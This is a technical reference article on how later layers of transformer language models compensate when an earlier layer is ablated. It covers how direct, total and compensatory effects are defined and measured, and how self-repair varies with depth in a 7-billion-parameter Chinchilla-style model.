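# Compensation between layers in transformer language models and how it varies with depth

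## What does it mean for one layer of a language model to compensate for another?

Each layer of a transformer language model, such as GPT-3, adds something to the model's prediction. When a researcher disables one layer while the model is running, later layers often change their outputs in ways that replace part of what the disabled layer would have added. This is called compensation, and it makes the prediction suffer less than the size of the missing contribution would suggest.

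Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks. They commonly judge how much a part of a network matters by disabling it and measuring how much worse the network performs. If other parts compensate, this test underestimates the disabled part's importance, and a part that contributes a lot in the intact model can look dispensable.

### The parts of a transformer

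A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the most popular design, the decoder-only transformer. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding.

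After the embedding step, each layer computes an output from the current vector at each position in the text and adds it to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite.

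Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel: each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, collects information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The output of the whole attention layer is simply the sum of the outputs of its heads. Next comes an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), which handles each position separately and consists of neurons. In the basic design a neuron computes one number from the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by the result. Authors usually number the pairs, so that attention layer 18 and MLP layer 18 stand next to each other in the stack. If z(l) is the stream after pair l, and a(l) and m(l) are the outputs of its attention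 and MLP layers, then

z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

A component is anything that adds its output to the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024) use the term in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* for whole attention and MLP layers, single heads and single neurons.

To make a prediction, the model first normalises the finished stream with either LayerNorm or the simpler RMSNorm, which divides the stream by one number, the normalisation scale. In RMSNorm, this number is the square root of the mean of the squared entries, so a longer vector is divided by a larger number. The unembedding matrix then converts the result into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers often shift the logits to make their average zero.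 The answer logit is the shifted score of the token under study. For the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", from the collection of facts used in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023), it would be the shifted score of "baseball".

Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, the answer logit is a sum too. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the outputs of all components at the last position, with the embedding among them, let w be the direction in the stream that corresponds to the answer token, and let σ be the normalisation scale. Then, apart from a constant in some models,

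answer logit = (c₁·w + c₂·w + … + cₙ·w) / σ

Each term is one component's own contribution to the answer, positive if it supports the answer and negative if it counts against it. The terms add together, but the components do not work independently. Attention layer 20 computes its output from a stream that already contains the output of attention layer 18, so a change at layer 18 can alter layer 20's term. Compensation between layers happens through this dependence.

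Most of the models in the experiments on compensation have the ordinary residual stream, but the plain sum above does not describe every current model. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), layers in Kimi K3, a 93-layer model from 2026, also draw on the residual streams of earlier layers through an attention score. The sum would need changes to fit that model.

### Ablation and the damage it ought to do

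To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the component's output with something uninformative, and lets everything after it compute as usual. The replacement may be a vector of zeros, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on some other prompt, which is called resample ablation. Zeros are the simplest choice but somewhat risky. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on the average output as a kind of constant. They found that zeros gave noisy results and used averages instead, whereas McGrath and colleagues used outputs from other prompts.

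Ablating a component removes its own term, or nearly all of it, from the sum that gives the answer logit. Later components that used its output now receive a poorer input, so one would expect their terms to get worse too. By this reasoning, the answer logit should fall by at least as much as the component contributed, and possibly by much more.

McGrath and colleagues started with this expectation but found that it did not hold. In a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, they compared each layer's contribution to the answer logit with the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and most layers, the drop was smaller than the contribution. In a hypothetical example from Rushing and Nanda, a head adds 0.5 to the answer logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. By the formula for the answer logit, the missing 0.3 must come from changes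 in the terms of later components, the normalisation scale, or both.

### Redundancy, erasure and self-repair

It is tempting to say that the model had a spare copy of the information, and to leave it at that. A small model with two components shows why this will not do. McGrath and colleagues consider a network with a single input u. Its first component passes the input on, so that x = u. Its second component computes some function f of x and u, and the output is the sum of the two:

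y = x + f(x, u)

Suppose the first component writes x, which is normally u, and the second component reads x and writes f(x), so that their combined output is y = x + f(x). Ablating the first component sets x to 0. McGrath and colleagues asked which functions f would leave y unchanged, and they give two. In the first, which they call erasure, f(x) = −x, so the second component cancels whatever the first one wrote and y is 0 with or without the ablation. In the second, which they call self-repair, f(x) is 0 when x = u and u otherwise, so y is u with or without the ablation.

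Redundancy would mean that the second component supplies u regardless of x. In the equation above, this gives f = u, so the ablation still lowers y from 2u to u. A redundant copy hides the loss only if the two copies are combined in a way that gives one copy the same effect as both. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the results of two identical circuits pass through a logical OR. The table shows all four cases for u = 1, with x equal to 1 in the intact network and 0 after the ablation.

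| Case | f, intact | Output, intact | f, after ablation | Output, after ablation | Fall in output | Change in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy, copies added | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Redundancy, copies joined by OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Neither kind of redundancy reproduces the puzzle, in which an ablation has a smaller effect than the ablated component's contribution. When the copies add up, the effect equals the first component's contribution, as the simple expectation predicts. When an OR combines them, the ablation has no effect, but the first component also contributed nothing beyond what the other copy already provided. For the effect to be smaller than the contribution, something after the ablated component must change, and in the table f changes only under erasure and self-repair.

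In both cases f rises by 1 when x is removed, so the rise alone doesn't show which one happened. They differ in what the second component was doing before the ablation. Under erasure, it was already active and counteracting the answer, and the ablation removed what it was counteracting. Rushing and Nanda call the resulting loss of opposition anti-erasure. Under self-repair, the second component was inactive and took over only after the ablation. It would have looked irrelevant in the intact model, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) argues that measurements on the intact model can indeed fail to distinguish dormant backups from irrelevant components.

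The two functions also have different requirements. Erasure requires only x, because the second component only has to output the negative of its input. Elhage and colleagues noticed hints of this in 2021, in neurons whose output weights pointed almost opposite to their input weights, and suggested that such neurons might clear space in the stream. Self-repair also requires the second component to obtain u by a route that does not run through x, and to keep its contribution small while x is working normally. So self-repair does presuppose some redundancy in the information available to the second component, and a mechanism that brings the spare copy into use.

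Real components offset only part of a loss, which makes the ambiguity worse. In the example of the head that adds 0.5, ablating the head could lower the combined contribution of the head and a later component by 0.2 in two ways. The later component might have been subtracting 0.3 and stop when the head is ablated, so the combined contribution falls from 0.2 to 0. Or it might have been idle and start adding 0.3, so the combined contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

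Both patterns seem to occur in the same network. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on a sample prompt, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more than in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many MLP layers had been lowering the answer logit and now lowered it less. They described such examples as largely anecdotal and went on to measure every layer. They called the later attention layer's increase the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Rushing and Nanda use "self-repair" more broadly than in the toy model, for any response that offsets the lost contribution, whether a later component starts to help or stops hindering. Most later discussion uses the term in this wider sense.

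### From backup heads to the dispute of 2026

Wang and colleagues first reported this behaviour while tracing how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, chooses the name that ends a sentence. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". When they ablated all the heads that copy the correct name to the output, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported compensation for whole layers of a much larger model, using prompts about facts. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families on general text and found that compensation still occurred, but was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Researchers have since disagreed about what these experiments detected. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad,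 Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the apparent repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measure such a release but also find a further response from other components.

Compensation also varies with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer of their model in turn, the response of the later layers closely matched the lost contribution if the ablated layer was in the middle or later parts of the model, but hardly at all if it was near the beginning or at the very end.

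## How are direct, total and compensatory effects measured?

Comparing compensation at different depths requires measuring how much each layer contributes to the answer in the intact model, how much removing that layer changes the answer logit, and how much the later layers change in response. McGrath and colleagues took their definitions of these quantities from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of interventions.

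### Total, direct and indirect effects

McGrath and colleagues treat the model as a causal system in which each activation is a fixed function of the prompt and earlier activations. An intervention, written do(Z = z′), replaces the function for one activation Z with the constant z′. Z then no longer depends on anything before it, but later activations are still computed from it as usual. Zero, mean and resample ablation are all interventions of this kind and differ only in the choice of z′.

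Let Z be a layer's output at the last position, z its ordinary value on the prompt, and z′ its replacement. Let Y be the answer logit and M all the other activations, which have the values m in the intact model and m′ after the ablation. The effects of the intervention are then

total effect = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y

direct effect = Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)) − Y

indirect effect = Y(do(Z = z, M = m′)) − Y

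To measure a layer's total effect, the researcher changes its output and lets everything else respond. To measure the direct effect, the researcher makes the same change but holds everything else at its value from the intact run. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the layer's ordinary output and sets the other activations to the values they would have had after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues' formula takes m′ from a run on the replacement prompt, but measuring compensation requires the values from the ablated run, because compensation is the other layers' response to that one change.

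A component's direct and total effects can differ greatly, as in a hypothetical circuit from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). A head in the first layer copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Ablating the neuron has a direct effect on that logit. If the head adds nothing to the logit directly, ablating it lowers the logit only by removing half of the neuron's input, so the head's total effect is entirely indirect.

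An output at an earlier position can't have a direct effect on the prediction at the last position, because an attention head has to move the information there.

### Why a layer's own term is its direct effect

As before, the answer logit is the sum of c·w/σ over every component's output c. One vector w can combine the unembedding with the centring and learned gain of the final normalisation because these steps are all linear. The only nonlinear step is the division by σ, because σ depends on the whole residual stream.

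Now replace the output of component k, cₖ, with another vector c*, and hold σ and all the other outputs fixed. When we subtract the old logit from the new one, every other term cancels:

change in answer logit = (c*·w − cₖ·w) / σ

If c* is zero, the change is −cₖ·w/σ, which is the component's own term in the sum with its sign reversed. So the researcher can find the direct effect without ablating anything, by passing the component's output alone through the final normalisation and the unembedding, using the value of σ from the full run. This is called direct logit attribution.

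The sign needs some care. By the causal definition, ablating a helpful component has a negative direct effect. McGrath and colleagues derive this difference but then equate it with the component's contribution, which is positive, and they use the contribution in their measurements. This reference does the same. DE is the component's contribution in the intact model:

DE(k) = cₖ·w / σ

The direct effect is positive if the component supports the answer. The total effect (TE) is the answer's logit after ablation minus its logit in the intact model, so it is negative if ablation lowers the logit.

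Holding σ fixed is a simplification, because removing a component usually changes the length of the stream and therefore σ. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they compared the fixed-scale readout with a direct effect computed by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the scale. The two differed on average by 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% interval 30% to 66%). The difference was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

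A smaller comparison in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) was more reassuring. For three neurons in MLP layer 10, the unembedding readout and direct effects from path patching, a method explained below, showed essentially the same pattern and differed only in magnitude. The fixed-scale readout can therefore show which components help and which hinder, but the exact effect sizes depend on a convention. Its advantage is that its terms add up to the answer logit, which the accounting of compensation relies on.

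### Two formulas for compensation

Let DE′(j) be the direct effect of component j in the ablated run, still divided by the σ of the intact run. McGrath and colleagues define the compensatory effect as the total change in the direct effects of all later layers:

CE(k) = sum over all layers j after k of [DE′(j) − DE(j)]

If k is an attention layer, the sum includes the MLP layer with the same number, because it comes next in the stack. With the scale fixed, CE is the indirect effect of the ablation on the answer logit. It is compensation only if it counteracts the direct loss.

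Rushing and Nanda start from the total effect and subtract the change in the ablated head's own term:

self-repair = TE − [DE′(k) − DE(k)]

To see where the two formulas differ, write out everything that can change the answer logit. The ablated component's term changes, the later terms change, and the final division uses a new scale σ′. This gives

TE = [DE′(k) − DE(k)] + CE(k) + N

N = (σ/σ′ − 1) × (sum of all DE′)

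where N is the part due to the change of scale. Rushing and Nanda's self-repair is therefore CE + N. If the ablation makes the stream shorter, σ′ is smaller than σ and the division leaves a larger logit, even if no later layer has done anything different. Their formula counts this as self-repair, while CE leaves it out. When N is zero and the replacement output is neutral, so that DE′(k) = 0, both reduce to CE = TE + DE.

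Whether a change in the normalisation scale σ counts as part of the damage or part of the response depends on how σ is treated. In Pythia-160M, for example, attention and MLP layers with the same number read the stream in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. CE is zero by construction for such a head, but Rushing and Nanda's formula can still give a positive value. If one recomputed the scale as Baroni and colleagues do, the direct effect would account for the whole change in the logit after zero ablation, and no repair would be measured.

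Gupta and colleagues write the loss that reaches the output as the removed contribution minus three separate terms: the release of suppression by one group of heads, the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and the normalisation term. The first two together make up the compensatory effect (CE). The table shows how the symbols correspond.

| This reference | McGrath and colleagues | Rushing and Nanda | Gupta and colleagues |
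|---|---|---|---|
| DE | Δunembed | DE of the head | D, for zero ablation |
| TE | Δablate | Δlogit | −H |
| CE | CE | summed ΔDE of later heads and MLP layers | R + B |
| CE + N | no symbol | self-repair | D − H |

The scores in the last three columns differ slightly. McGrath and colleagues use the logit of the intact model's most likely token, whereas Rushing and Nanda use the logit of the token that actually comes next in the text. Gupta and colleagues use the difference between the logits of two names, so a component that raises both equally does not affect the score. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer such differences, but warn that a difference can also grow because the wrong answer's logit has fallen. They advise against using probabilities for this kind of work. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so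 the components' separate contributions would not sum to their combined effect.

### The procedure, step by step

For one prompt and one layer k, the measurement by McGrath and colleagues works as follows.

1. Run the intact model on the prompt. Store the output of every attention and MLP layer at the last position, the scale σ, and the most likely next token.
2. Compute DE for every layer from the stored outputs.
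3. Run the model on another prompt from the same dataset and store the output of layer k.
4. Run the model on the original prompt again. At layer k, overwrite the output with the one from the other prompt, and let all later layers compute from the altered stream.
5. Read the direct effect of every layer again, for the same token as before, and record the new answer logit.
6. Subtract the intact values from the new ones to get TE and CE.
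7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with other replacement prompts and average the effects.

In step 5, the second reading has to use the scale of the intact run. McGrath and colleagues do not say so explicitly, but they do state that layers before the ablated one keep exactly the same direct effect, which would be false if they divided the second reading by a new scale. Rushing and Nanda say they use the original scale throughout. McGrath and colleagues also leave the token embedding out of the sum in their derivation, but this doesn't affect TE or CE at a fixed scale, since an ablation doesn't change the embedding.

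The averaging in step 7 is necessary because a single replacement can itself raise or lower the answer logit. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts and found that the ablated layer's own term averaged near zero but varied substantially between replacements. They ran a separate ablation with each replacement, then averaged the effects. Averaging the 15 outputs first and inserting the mean would be a mean ablation, which can give a different effect because later layers are not linear.

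The model has 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers, and the dataset has 1,209 prompts. With 15 replacements for each layer and prompt, the measurements require about 1.2 million ablated runs.

### A worked example, overcorrection and breakage

In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the answer logit by only 0.2. If the replacement is neutral, adding nothing to the logit, the head's own term falls by 0.5. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model makes up for 60% of the loss. If the replacement instead added 0.1 to the logit, the head's own term would fall by only 0.4, and self-repair would be 0.2. The table compares the neutral case with some invented ones, in which the normalisation scale stays fixed.

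| Case | DE | TE | CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Partial compensation | 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Overcorrection | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Downstream breakage | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Partial compensation for a head that opposes the answer | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

Overcorrection means the later components add more than the ablated one contributed, so the model favours the answer more strongly than before. Gupta and colleagues measured this on sentences like the one about Mary and John. In Pythia-410M, they ablated heads that retrieve the correct name, which removed 0.797 logits of direct contribution. The model's preference for the correct name still rose by 0.067 logits, so the rest of the model, including the final normalisation, supplied 0.864.

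Rushing and Nanda call the opposite response "downstream breakage", in which later components do worse because they have lost an input they relied on. In an extreme example, the head in the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit has a DE of zero, and the entire fall in the logit appears as a negative CE in the neuron after it.

The last two rows of the table have the same CE but different interpretations. In the last row, the head was lowering the answer logit, and later components offset part of the gain from ablating it. A negative CE indicates breakage only if the ablated component was raising the answer logit. CE counts as compensation only when it has the same sign as DE.

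Gains and losses can also occur in the same run and partly cancel in the sum. Gupta and colleagues removed a contribution of 0.888 logits from Pythia-2.8B in the same way, and the preference for the correct name fell by 0.476. They then repeated the ablation while holding the main backup heads, and two heads that normally suppress the answer, at their outputs from the intact run. The preference fell by 1.770, about twice the contribution removed. Holding heads fixed is itself an intervention, so the extra loss may differ from the losses in an ordinary ablation. But it suggests that the net compensation of 0.412 in the ordinary run is what remained after considerable losses offset part of the gains.

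When DE is close to zero, even a tiny change in later layers comes to several hundred per cent of it, so a few such prompts can dominate an average percentage. When Rushing and Nanda estimated how much of a head's direct effect the normalisation step restores, they kept only the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest and clipped each percentage to between 0 and 100. Gupta and colleagues instead divide the average compensation by the average loss. These methods can give different figures for the same ablations.

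### Patching in both directions

Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the original activation is necessary for the answer "Rome", while copying from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether the clean activation is enough to restore that answer. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score other models' responses, supports copying in both directions for the same purposes.

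Backup components are one reason the two tests can disagree. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting one of them in a clean run leaves the answer intact, so neither head looks necessary. Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so that test identifies both heads. If the answer instead requires both heads, corrupting either one disrupts it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

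Studies of compensation mostly patch from corrupted to clean, to see how the model responds to losing information. Less is lost when the two prompts are closely matched. An output from "The Louvre is in" still carries the information that the sentence is in English and should continue with a place, so later layers only have to make up for the missing landmark. An output from an unrelated prompt removes more. Patching from clean to corrupted doesn't avoid responses from later layers, since a layer that cancels part of an earlier layer's output may also cancel part of a restored output.

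Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, used the clean-to-corrupted direction on Llama 3.2 1B. Their paired prompts asked the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the persona assigned to the model, such as a good or a bad student. They chose questions that the model answered correctly under only one of the two personas. They measured a layer's direct effect by swapping its output just before the final normalisation, where no later layer could respond. They subtracted this from the total effect to get the indirect effect, much as Rushing and Nanda do to get self-repair. Only MLP layers near the end of the model had any direct effect, and the early MLP layers affected the output entirely through later ones.

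### Following a single path

Ordinary patching alters the input of every later component. In path patching, the researcher lets the change reach only one target. If the target is the model's output, the result is the direct effect. If it is a later head, the result shows how that head responds to the change while the rest of its input stays the same.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain why it matters to separate direct from indirect effects when one component corrects another. Component A may affect the output only through B, or A may affect the output directly while B reads A's signal and cancels part of it. Ordinary patching of A measures only the net effect, which can be the same in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them because A affects the output directly only in the second case.

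Gupta and colleagues similarly removed the output of the retrieval heads from the input of selected later heads only. The backup heads' direct contribution rose on average after a full ablation, but it hardly changed or fell slightly after this partial removal. So the direct loss of the retrieval signal was not enough to make these heads respond, and their response to the full ablation must have depended on changes in other components.

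The compensatory effect cannot show such chains, because each change is assigned to the component that finally writes it into the answer logit. If layer 19 responds to an ablation only by sending a signal to layer 20, the whole change appears under layer 20. Ahmad and colleagues argue that direct readouts become less reliable further from the output, and that this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. They measure a later component's contribution with a second intervention. After altering the early component, they replace the later component's activation with its value on a partner prompt that has the opposite answer, and record how much the model's preference for the correct answer falls. They repeat this replacement in the intact model and take the difference between the two falls as the component's response. This includes the later component's effects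 through the layers after it, but such responses can overlap, so unlike direct effects, they don't add up to the total change.

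## What happened when every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model was ablated?

McGrath and colleagues originally wanted to automate ablation studies with an algorithm that ablates one component after another. This led them to study how a network's computation changes under repeated ablation, and then to ablate each attention and MLP layer of one model in turn.

### The model and the prompts

The model follows Chinchilla's architecture and training recipe, scaled down to about 7 billion parameters with correspondingly less training data. It was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step, and without any variant that skips whole layers. Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2 small has backup heads because dropout forced it to learn to manage without some of its parts. McGrath and colleagues say their result disproves this explanation, but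 it shows only that compensation can arise without dropout. Dropout could still strengthen compensation in models trained with it.

The source of the 1,209 prompts is less clear. McGrath and colleagues call them the CounterFact dataset and credit it to Wang and colleagues, but Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced CounterFact in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, as a test for methods that edit facts stored in a model. The full dataset contains 21,919 records, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), so 1,209 prompts can't be all of it. The ablation study most likely used the CounterFact prompts that an older model, GPT-2 XL, completes correctly. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) count exactly 1,209 of these in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, although Meng and colleagues describe a random sample of 1,000.

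Meng and colleagues collected the prompts by having GPT-2 XL continue a template about a subject until it named the correct answer, then keeping the text up to that point. Some prompts therefore include words that the model added, and these can give the answer away. Saynova and colleagues give the example "professionally plays the sport of ice", which continues with "hockey" whoever the athlete is. They flagged 510 of the 1,209 prompts as ones that GPT-2 XL might complete from the wording or from a typical-sounding name, and estimated that about 478 require it to recall the fact. Eight prompts contain the word "not", such as "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", where the dataset counts "French" as correct.

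These labels apply to GPT-2 XL, and the Chinchilla model may complete some of the prompts differently. The measured effects are still valid, because McGrath and colleagues scored whichever token the model ranked first, right or wrong, but they probably don't describe factual recall alone. The mixture could also affect how the results vary with depth. In GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, Saynova and colleagues found that late MLP layers at the last position were critical when the model guessed or relied on cues, whereas exact recall depended on middle MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues did not separate these cases.

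Each ablation replaced a layer's output only at the last token of the prompt. Ablating an attention layer on the prompt about Honus Wagner therefore left intact whatever the model had computed about him at the position of his name. A later attention layer could retrieve that information without using the ablated layer's output.

A layer's output can be replaced with zeros, an average, or the layer's output on another prompt. An appendix to the study also considers using its output on a noisy version of the same prompt. McGrath and colleagues used outputs from other prompts so that the replacement was always something the layer produces in ordinary use. Zeros are usually unfamiliar input for a network if whole layers were never removed during its training. The other prompts came from the same collection of facts as the original, so the ablation mainly removed information specific to the original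 prompt.

### Two examples

Attention layer 20, which made up for layer 18 on one prompt, also compensated on a second prompt that McGrath and colleagues describe. In both cases, they had ablated an attention layer that contributed a lot to the answer. Since the other later attention layers hardly changed, the researchers concluded that the layers of a language model are fairly loosely coupled, meaning that an ablation affects only a few of the layers after it.

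The MLP layers responded differently. Their direct effects varied with depth in nearly the same pattern before and after the ablation, but many were closer to zero afterward. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the MLP layers opposing the answer perform erasure, and do less of it when there is less to cancel.

The other attention layers may use layer 18 even though they stayed stable when it was ablated. Besides replacing the lost contribution to the answer logit, layer 20 might have written the information that later layers normally read from layer 18, in which case those layers could have stayed the same. McGrath and colleagues point out that one would have to ablate several layers together to tell whether this happened or the later layers simply don't use layer 18.

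### From the early layers to the last ones

The full experiment covered 64 layers and 1,209 prompts, which gives 77,376 pairs of a direct and a compensatory effect. For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line to its 1,209 pairs and reported the line's slope and R², the share of the variation in the compensatory effect that the line accounts for. They also plotted the effects for ablated MLP layers but summarized slopes and R² only for attention layers, so the figures by depth below describe only attention-layer ablations.

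Ablating an early attention layer had a large total effect, even though the layer had almost no direct effect. Nearly all of the change therefore came from the later layers, and where the answer logit fell, it fell because the ablation disrupted those layers. Across prompts, the compensatory effect of these ablations had little relation to the direct effect.

Further into the model, the two effects became closely related, with later layers compensating more on prompts where the ablated layer had contributed more. The relation was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where the fitted line accounted for 92% of the variance. McGrath and colleagues sometimes call this part of the model intermediate and sometimes intermediate-late. The second term suits layer 23 better, since it is almost three quarters of the way through the model.

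The later layers compensated for only part of the loss. At every layer after layer 13, the slope was below 1, so each additional logit of direct effect came with less than one additional logit of compensation. The response was strongest in the middle layers, where McGrath and colleagues estimate that the later layers together restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a middle layer that adds 1 to the answer logit would lower that logit by about 0.3.

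The relation weakened again in the last few layers. These layers contributed directly to the answer logit, but few layers come after them to compensate. Only one MLP layer follows attention layer 32, and no layer follows that MLP layer, so its compensatory effect is zero by definition.

### Why the total effect is a poor guide to the direct effect

McGrath and colleagues correlated direct effects with compensatory effects and, separately, with total effects. They used the second correlation to test whether unembedding and ablation identify the same layers as important, and found little agreement except in the late layers.

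| Ablated layer | Direct effect | Relation of DE to TE | Relation of DE to CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Almost none, though TE is large | Weak | Weak |
| Middle and later | Often considerable | Mostly weak | Strong, closest at layer 23 |
| Last few | Considerable | Strong | Weak |

The direct effect predicts the response of the later layers well but the total effect badly, because the total effect is the small difference left after compensation cancels most of the direct effect, and small irregularities in compensation can change that difference a lot. For example, if a layer contributes 1 logit on one prompt and 2 on another, and later layers restore 70% each time, the compensatory effects are 0.7 and 1.4, and the answer logit falls by 0.3 and 0.6. If the response on the second prompt is stronger by 0.3, its compensatory effect is 1.7, still far above 0.7. But the answer logit now falls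 by 0.3 on both prompts, even though the layer contributed twice as much to the second.

When one of the last layers is ablated, few or no later layers remain to respond, so the total effect is nearly the direct effect with its sign reversed. The relation between direct and compensatory effects also disappears there.

Compensation is a serious problem for an algorithm that ablates components to decide which to keep. If the algorithm ranks components by total effect, its ranking partly reflects how other layers respond to the ablation. McGrath and colleagues warn that the most important components may also be the ones whose loss the network compensates for best. They find it somewhat reassuring that compensation is usually below 100%, so ablating an important layer still has a detectable effect.

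It is harder to decide which layers are responsible for an answer. If attention layer 18 produces the answer in the intact model, but layer 20 and several MLP layers preserve most of it when layer 18 is ablated, one could credit either layer 18 alone or all of these layers together. McGrath and colleagues do not settle this, but they suggest that the theory of actual causality might help, since it deals with cases where a backup cause would have produced the same outcome.

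### From attention layers to MLP layers

McGrath and colleagues also split the compensatory effect into contributions from later attention layers and later MLP layers. When they ablated early layers, changes in the attention layers contributed considerably more. When they ablated layer 22, changes in the MLP layers tracked the direct effect much more closely than changes in the attention layers did. When they ablated layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that had been opposing the answer.

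McGrath and colleagues write that the Hydra effect explains 92% of the variance at layer 23, which is the study's best-known number. But they introduced the name for a later attention layer whose contribution grows when an earlier one is ablated, and at layer 23 such growth contributed almost nothing. The 92% measures how closely the reduction in MLP opposition tracked the contribution of the ablated attention layer. An attention layer does take over in the example of layers 18 and 20, but those layers are in a shallower part of the model.

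The restored share does not identify which layers responded. The compensatory effect is the sum of an attention part and an MLP part, so fitting a line to each part against the same direct effects gives two slopes that add up to the slope of the whole. A total slope of 0.7 could consist of 0.6 from attention layers and 0.1 from MLP layers, or the reverse. The restored share could therefore stay the same from one depth to another even if one kind of layer replaced the other as its source.

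The shift may depend on which attention layers come after the ablated one. A shortage of them can't explain it, since nine attention layers and ten MLP layers follow attention layer 23, with layers numbered from 1 to 32. But attention layer 20, which took over in both examples, runs before layers 22 and 23, so it can't respond to an ablation there. If only a few attention layers can supply this kind of answer, later ablations would leave the MLP layers as the main source of compensation. McGrath and colleagues did not test this, which would have required checking whether the same attention layers, and the same heads within them, take over on many prompts.

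It is also unclear what the opposing MLP layers do in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues followed only the model's top-ranked token. An MLP layer that lowers this token's logit might be counteracting that answer, or it might be making the model less confident in general by lowering whichever token is ahead. They raise the second possibility, a "recalibration" effect that one could look for by measuring many tokens. They argue that in either case the neurons in these layers may have no clear meaning in terms of the prompt, because they respond to what the model has already computed. If MLP layers regularly undo part of what an attention layer writes, the attention layer's direct effect overstates how much of its contribution reaches the output.

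*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later found opposition between layers in other undamaged models. It compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, treating each attention layer and its MLP layer as one. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite. This may well be a different phenomenon from the one in the Chinchilla model, because it was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and concerns the whole vector, most of which may be unrelated to the answer logit.

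### The limits of the experiment

The whole depth profile comes from one model and one kind of text. Rushing and Nanda list two limitations of the study, that it uses only CounterFact and that it ablates entire layers. CounterFact prompts are unusual text because they are short and end just before a name or a noun. McGrath and colleagues ask how often the effect occurs across a model's full training data, and whether the length of the text matters.

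Measuring whole layers can also hide changes in individual heads. If one head in layer 20 gained 0.5 and another lost 0.4 after an ablation, the layer would seem to have gained only 0.1. The study also does not identify what the later layers detect. An attention layer that compensates might respond to the absence of the earlier layer's output, or to something else in the residual stream that changes along with it.

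Every measurement concerns the answer logit. A layer may also write information that later layers use for other purposes, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the model restores that information too.

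## What does it mean that compensation explains 92% of the variance at one layer?

The 92% comes from the straight line that McGrath and colleagues fitted to their results for attention layer 23. The line splits each prompt's compensatory effect into three parts:

CE = a + b·DE + e

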